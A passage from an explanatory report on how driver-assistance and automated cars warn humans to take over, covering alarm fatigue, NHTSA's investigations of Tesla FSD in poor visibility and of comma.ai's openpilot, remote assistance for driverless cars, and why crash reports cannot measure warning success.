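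These figures do not transfer directly to cars. A nurse can often wait several minutes without harming the patient, whereas a driver may have only a few seconds. Autopilot's reminders came about once every three miles in the fourth week, or 20 times an hour at 60 miles an hour, but a takeover request could be much rarer. The fast response to lethal-rhythm alarms suggests that people can act on a serious alarm among many trivial ones if they can tell it from the others. A car could therefore reserve one distinctive sound for takeover requests.

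### Warnings that people switch off

A person who finds an alarm annoying may switch it off, which prevents correct alarms as well as false ones. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a 2005–2006 survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff, in which 78% said that nuisance alarms reduced trust and caused clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately.

Drivers can be more tolerant of alerts. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) describes a survey of nearly 3,500 owners of cars with DriverFocus, which uses a camera to detect distraction and drowsiness. Most owners (87%) said they kept it on for most or all of their driving, and 70% wanted it in their next car. The few who had switched it off in their settings complained that the alerts were annoying and too frequent. The owners reported their own use, so the true rate could differ.

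Most drivers in the survey said they had received false alarms, so false alarms alone did not make most of them stop using the system. Some of these alarms were probably correct by the system's rules. Many drivers said they got one while changing lanes, most likely because they had looked sideways without using the turn signal.

IIHS reports that drivers find lane-departure warnings less annoying when the steering wheel vibrates than when the car makes a sound. It suggests that attention systems start with a gentle vibration and add sound only if the driver repeatedly seems inattentive or there is clear danger. More drivers might then leave the system on, but lower annoyance is only indirect evidence that they would.

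## How have these warnings worked on public roads?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers either scripted the hazard or ran the monitor without alerting anyone. Cars on public roads already combine a monitor, an alert and a human driver, but outsiders mostly learn from crashes how well they work together. The case closest to the example of the car in fog involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that can obey traffic signals and change lanes while the driver supervises. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether FSD detects when its cameras no longer have a clear view, and whether it warns the driver in time.

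### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

NHTSA opened the investigation on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD switched on had driven into sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles and set a broad goal of assessing whether the system reacted properly to poor visibility.

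On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a step that could lead to a recall, according to TTNews' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document for this second stage, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It counts nine crashes, one fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for investigators to examine. It defines the suspected defect more narrowly, as a failure to detect the degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately.

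FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which monitors the automation's own condition, and sent it to cars as a software update. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA does not say how many seconds before, but drivers in experiments took nearly three seconds on average just to resume control. A driver who relied on these alerts would have had little or no chance to respond.

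Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes of both types. In each, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A hazard alert relying on the same cameras would not have helped, because it could not warn of a vehicle the system had not detected. Radar could have provided more independent evidence, since fog affects it much less than it affects cameras. NHTSA has asked for records about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone.

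### Three of nine crashes

Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to the regulator. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have prevented the crash only if the driver had noticed it and responded well.

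However, all nine cases are crashes, so three out of nine is not the updated detector's success rate. The cases leave out every foggy drive on which the old detector worked, including any on which the new one might do worse. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency said its concerns applied to both versions.

Tesla has also tried to make the cameras less vulnerable. When NHTSA closed the first stage of the investigation, it noted that Tesla had described a "direct photon-counting" capability in an April 2025 earnings call, which Tesla said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If this works, drivers will need fewer warnings about glare, but they will still need warnings in thick fog, where too little light from the vehicle ahead may reach the camera.

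### A quieter alert

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking elsewhere would have been more likely to miss the new version. The change might still have been reasonable if the old alert often sounded unnecessarily, or if a louder alert followed when the problem became serious. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla in a letter why it had made the change and whether it had studied the effect on drivers (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

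The letter contains 24 numbered requests, and together they cover the whole chain from detection to action. The table gives some examples.

| Step | What the regulator asked for |
|---|---|
| Detection | The time between fog or glare coming into view and the system recognising it; counts of correct, false and missed detections |
| Timing | The time from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement |
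| Perception | The appearance, sound and duration of each alert, and whether a driver can dismiss it |
| Understanding | Tesla's assessment of whether customers' expectations match what the system can do in poor visibility |
| Action | Research on drivers' reaction times and on how hand position affects their ability to intervene |

The agency also asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real problems. A higher threshold would cause more such misses. It also requested the confidence value at which each alert appears.

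According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who is watching the road can usually see fog and glare, but cannot see how well the cameras work in them. A driver who has often seen the car handle light mist might reasonably take the absence of a warning to mean that the car can handle the next patch too.

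On 6 August 2026, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the requests, including those about the alerts before each crash, the design of driver alerts and the reduction of false detections (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The other answers were due on 12 August.

### What Tesla tells drivers

Tesla holds that the driver is responsible throughout. It has said that Autopilot and FSD require "fully attentive" drivers with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). On this view, a late alert is only a failed back-up, since the driver should already have seen the fog and slowed down.

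Some of the company's public statements give a different impression. In its July letter, the regulator quoted a Tesla post that said "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that said "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". When a user asked whether they could text while the system drove, Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". The regulator asked Tesla whether these and a dozen other statements were accurate and whether they implied more capability than the system has.

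These messages affect what drivers do when no alarm sounds. Most of the drivers who crashed in the test-track study by Victor and colleagues had expected the automation to act, and a driver who has read that FSD works in all conditions has even more reason to wait for the car to act.

Claims Journal describes an NBC News report that found 43 videos appearing to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026. The videos cannot show how common this is, but a yellow light without a chime would not alert a sleeping driver.

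### A detector that Tesla keeps secret

Tesla has not made the detector's method public. In December 2024, it asked the regulator to keep marked parts of its first answers confidential permanently. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argues that the answers explain in detail how FSD works in reduced visibility, and that competitors could use them to improve their own technology.

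The July letter names two pieces of software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and includes questions about their classification thresholds and how many training examples of fog, glare and dust each one had. These questions suggest a classifier that learned from labelled examples of bad visibility, but they do not rule out other methods. SelfOracle, by contrast, needed no such labels.

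The case therefore cannot show whether density or reconstruction error works as a warning signal on the road, but it does test the process that would turn any such signal into a warning for the driver. Fog, glare and dust are ordinary, foreseeable conditions. If the regulator's account is right, a large manufacturer with a detector built for them still failed to warn some drivers in time. A generative monitor might have detected the conditions sooner, but its designers would have faced the same choices about thresholds and chimes.

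### openpilot and stopped vehicles

A second investigation concerns openpilot, the driver-assistance software behind most of the BATON recordings. Owners add it to an ordinary car by installing a device from comma.ai. On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 30,000 of these devices after five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles, according to *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of 11. The agency has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", though apparently not yet in all five.

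One of the fatal crashes seems to have happened in Louisiana in February 2026. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that a Toyota hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died. The car was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers, so the crash may not show how comma.ai's own software would have behaved.

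It is not clear whether any of the drivers received an alert before impact. The regulator suspects that openpilot did not adequately detect or respond to the vehicles ahead, and software that has not detected a stopped car cannot warn about it. The devices have a camera that monitors drivers for distraction and drowsiness, but a driver who looks attentive would not trigger an alert. Openpilot's driving model estimates the chance of its own disengagement, but no public account shows whether those estimates rose before the crashes.

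comma.ai warns on its website that vehicles standing still in the same lane can affect the performance of its cruise control, and that the software limits how hard it can brake, according to IT之家. It also tells drivers to be ready to take over at any moment. But Lambert reports that the regulator quoted the company's promise of software that can "drive for hours without intervention". The website's warnings are general, so they don't alert a driver when the car is about to fail to detect a vehicle ahead.

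Other systems have had trouble with stopped vehicles too. NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two fatal crashes in 2024 in which Fords using partial automation hit stationary cars. In the Philadelphia crash, the Ford was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. NTSB concluded that at the legal speed, the car's collision-avoidance systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or reduce the damage. It also found that the driver was impaired by substance use and had probably been using a phone.

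Higher speed shortens the lead time even if the detector works equally well. If a car detects a stopped vehicle 100 metres ahead, for example, the driver has about five seconds before impact at 45 miles an hour and about three at 72. Braking from the higher speed also takes more than twice the distance.

### Driverless cars that call a remote human

A driverless car has nobody on board to take over, so some services let the car contact a person in a remote centre when its confidence is low. This person may answer a question, such as whether a lane is closed, while the car continues to steer and brake itself. Alternatively, the remote person may drive the car through a video link. In an emergency, a connection delay matters more with remote driving because it affects all of the steering, rather than only postponing an answer.

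A remote call suits a car that has time to wait. At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 40 metres in the three seconds that even a quick answer might take, and the remote person knows nothing about the scene at first. The car therefore needs to slow down or stop safely before the answer arrives, as the new UN rules require when nobody responds.

The number of cars that call at once can matter as much as the average number of calls. Suppose 1,000 cars each call once an hour and each call takes 30 seconds. On average, about eight staff are busy, so a team of 15 can usually answer promptly. If fog or a power cut then causes 500 cars to call within the same minute, the team can handle only 30 calls a minute, and the last car waits nearly 17 minutes. Such delays would be hard to see in average answer times because these events are rare. Lowering the threshold for calling would also lengthen the queue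 for cars that urgently need help.

Stopping to wait can be dangerous, because a car that stops in a moving lane exposes the people inside to the traffic behind. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in live motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Both cars had a driver at the wheel and driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles hit them, and both drivers died. Tesla redacted the accounts of what happened, so the public cannot tell whether the cars stopped because a driver had ignored an alert or for some other reason.

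Remote help also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether a recall had fixed a fault that caused driverless Waymo cars to pass stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. The agency's summary does not mention remote staff. If the software wrongly classified passing as safe, nothing would have triggered a call for help. If a car did call, the remote person could still have answered wrongly, perhaps because the bus's lights were hard to see on the video.

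An outsider would need to know four things to judge a remote service: how often cars request help, how long they wait at the busiest times, who controls the car while help is being given, and how often the help is wrong. The federal records discussed here contain none of this information.

### Why crash reports cannot give a success rate

Crash reports contain many failed warnings and very few successful ones, however good the system is. A failed warning may lead to a crash and an investigation, but nobody files a report when the driver responds to a warning by taking over, slowing down and driving on.

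Let H be the share of dangerous failures for which the car gives a timely warning. Let c₁ be the chance of a crash after such a warning, and c₀ the chance of a crash without one. The share of crashes that had a timely warning is then

H·c₁ / (H·c₁ + (1 − H)·c₀)

Crash reports alone can fail to distinguish two warning systems, even when one detects far more failures and its drivers respond far better. Suppose a car warns of 90% of failures, and its drivers crash in 1% of the cases with a warning and 30% of those without. Only 23% of the crashes will have had a timely warning, so the reports make the system look poor. If another car warns of only 50% of failures, and its drivers crash in 9% of the cases with a warning and 30% of those without, the share is again 23%.

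The nine Tesla crashes have the same limitation. They are strong evidence that the warning can fail in ordinary fog or glare, but they do not show how often it succeeds, or whether FSD crashes more often in fog than people who drive themselves. That comparison would require the number of miles each group drove in fog. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode but not for mileage by weather, so the answer would give a crash rate for all conditions together.

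The list of crashes is incomplete. Since 2021, a federal order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Tesla told the regulator, NHTSA, that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla blamed the late crash reports examined in a separate audit on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

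Some of the worst crashes may be the hardest to count. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, so the company's automatic system receives nothing, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* recounts that Ford learned of one of the fatal 2024 crashes from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when investigators contacted it after a month. Ford had designed its data programmes to evaluate the system internally, and they did not transmit crash data.

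A report may also lack the details needed to judge the warning. When NHTSA analysed 956 crashes in its earlier investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, it set aside 131 (14%) as indeterminate. Federal records contain other details, but redactions limit what the public can learn about such cases, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Drivers' accounts can fill some of the gaps, but they are hard to check. In a separate investigation of FSD's traffic violations, regulators said that many drivers in accidents had reported no warning before the car behaved erratically, according to FIPA's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*. Those drivers may be right, but they may also have missed a silent message on the screen or had reasons to blame the car. A timestamped log of every alert could settle whether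 a warning appeared before each crash.

To estimate a success rate, researchers would also need such logs from ordinary drives. They could take a random sample of drives in fog, use the video to identify when the system was failing, and count how often an alert came early enough and the driver responded. If Tesla kept records from before and after it removed the chime, researchers could also check whether drivers took over later once the alert was silent, allowing for other updates released at the same time.
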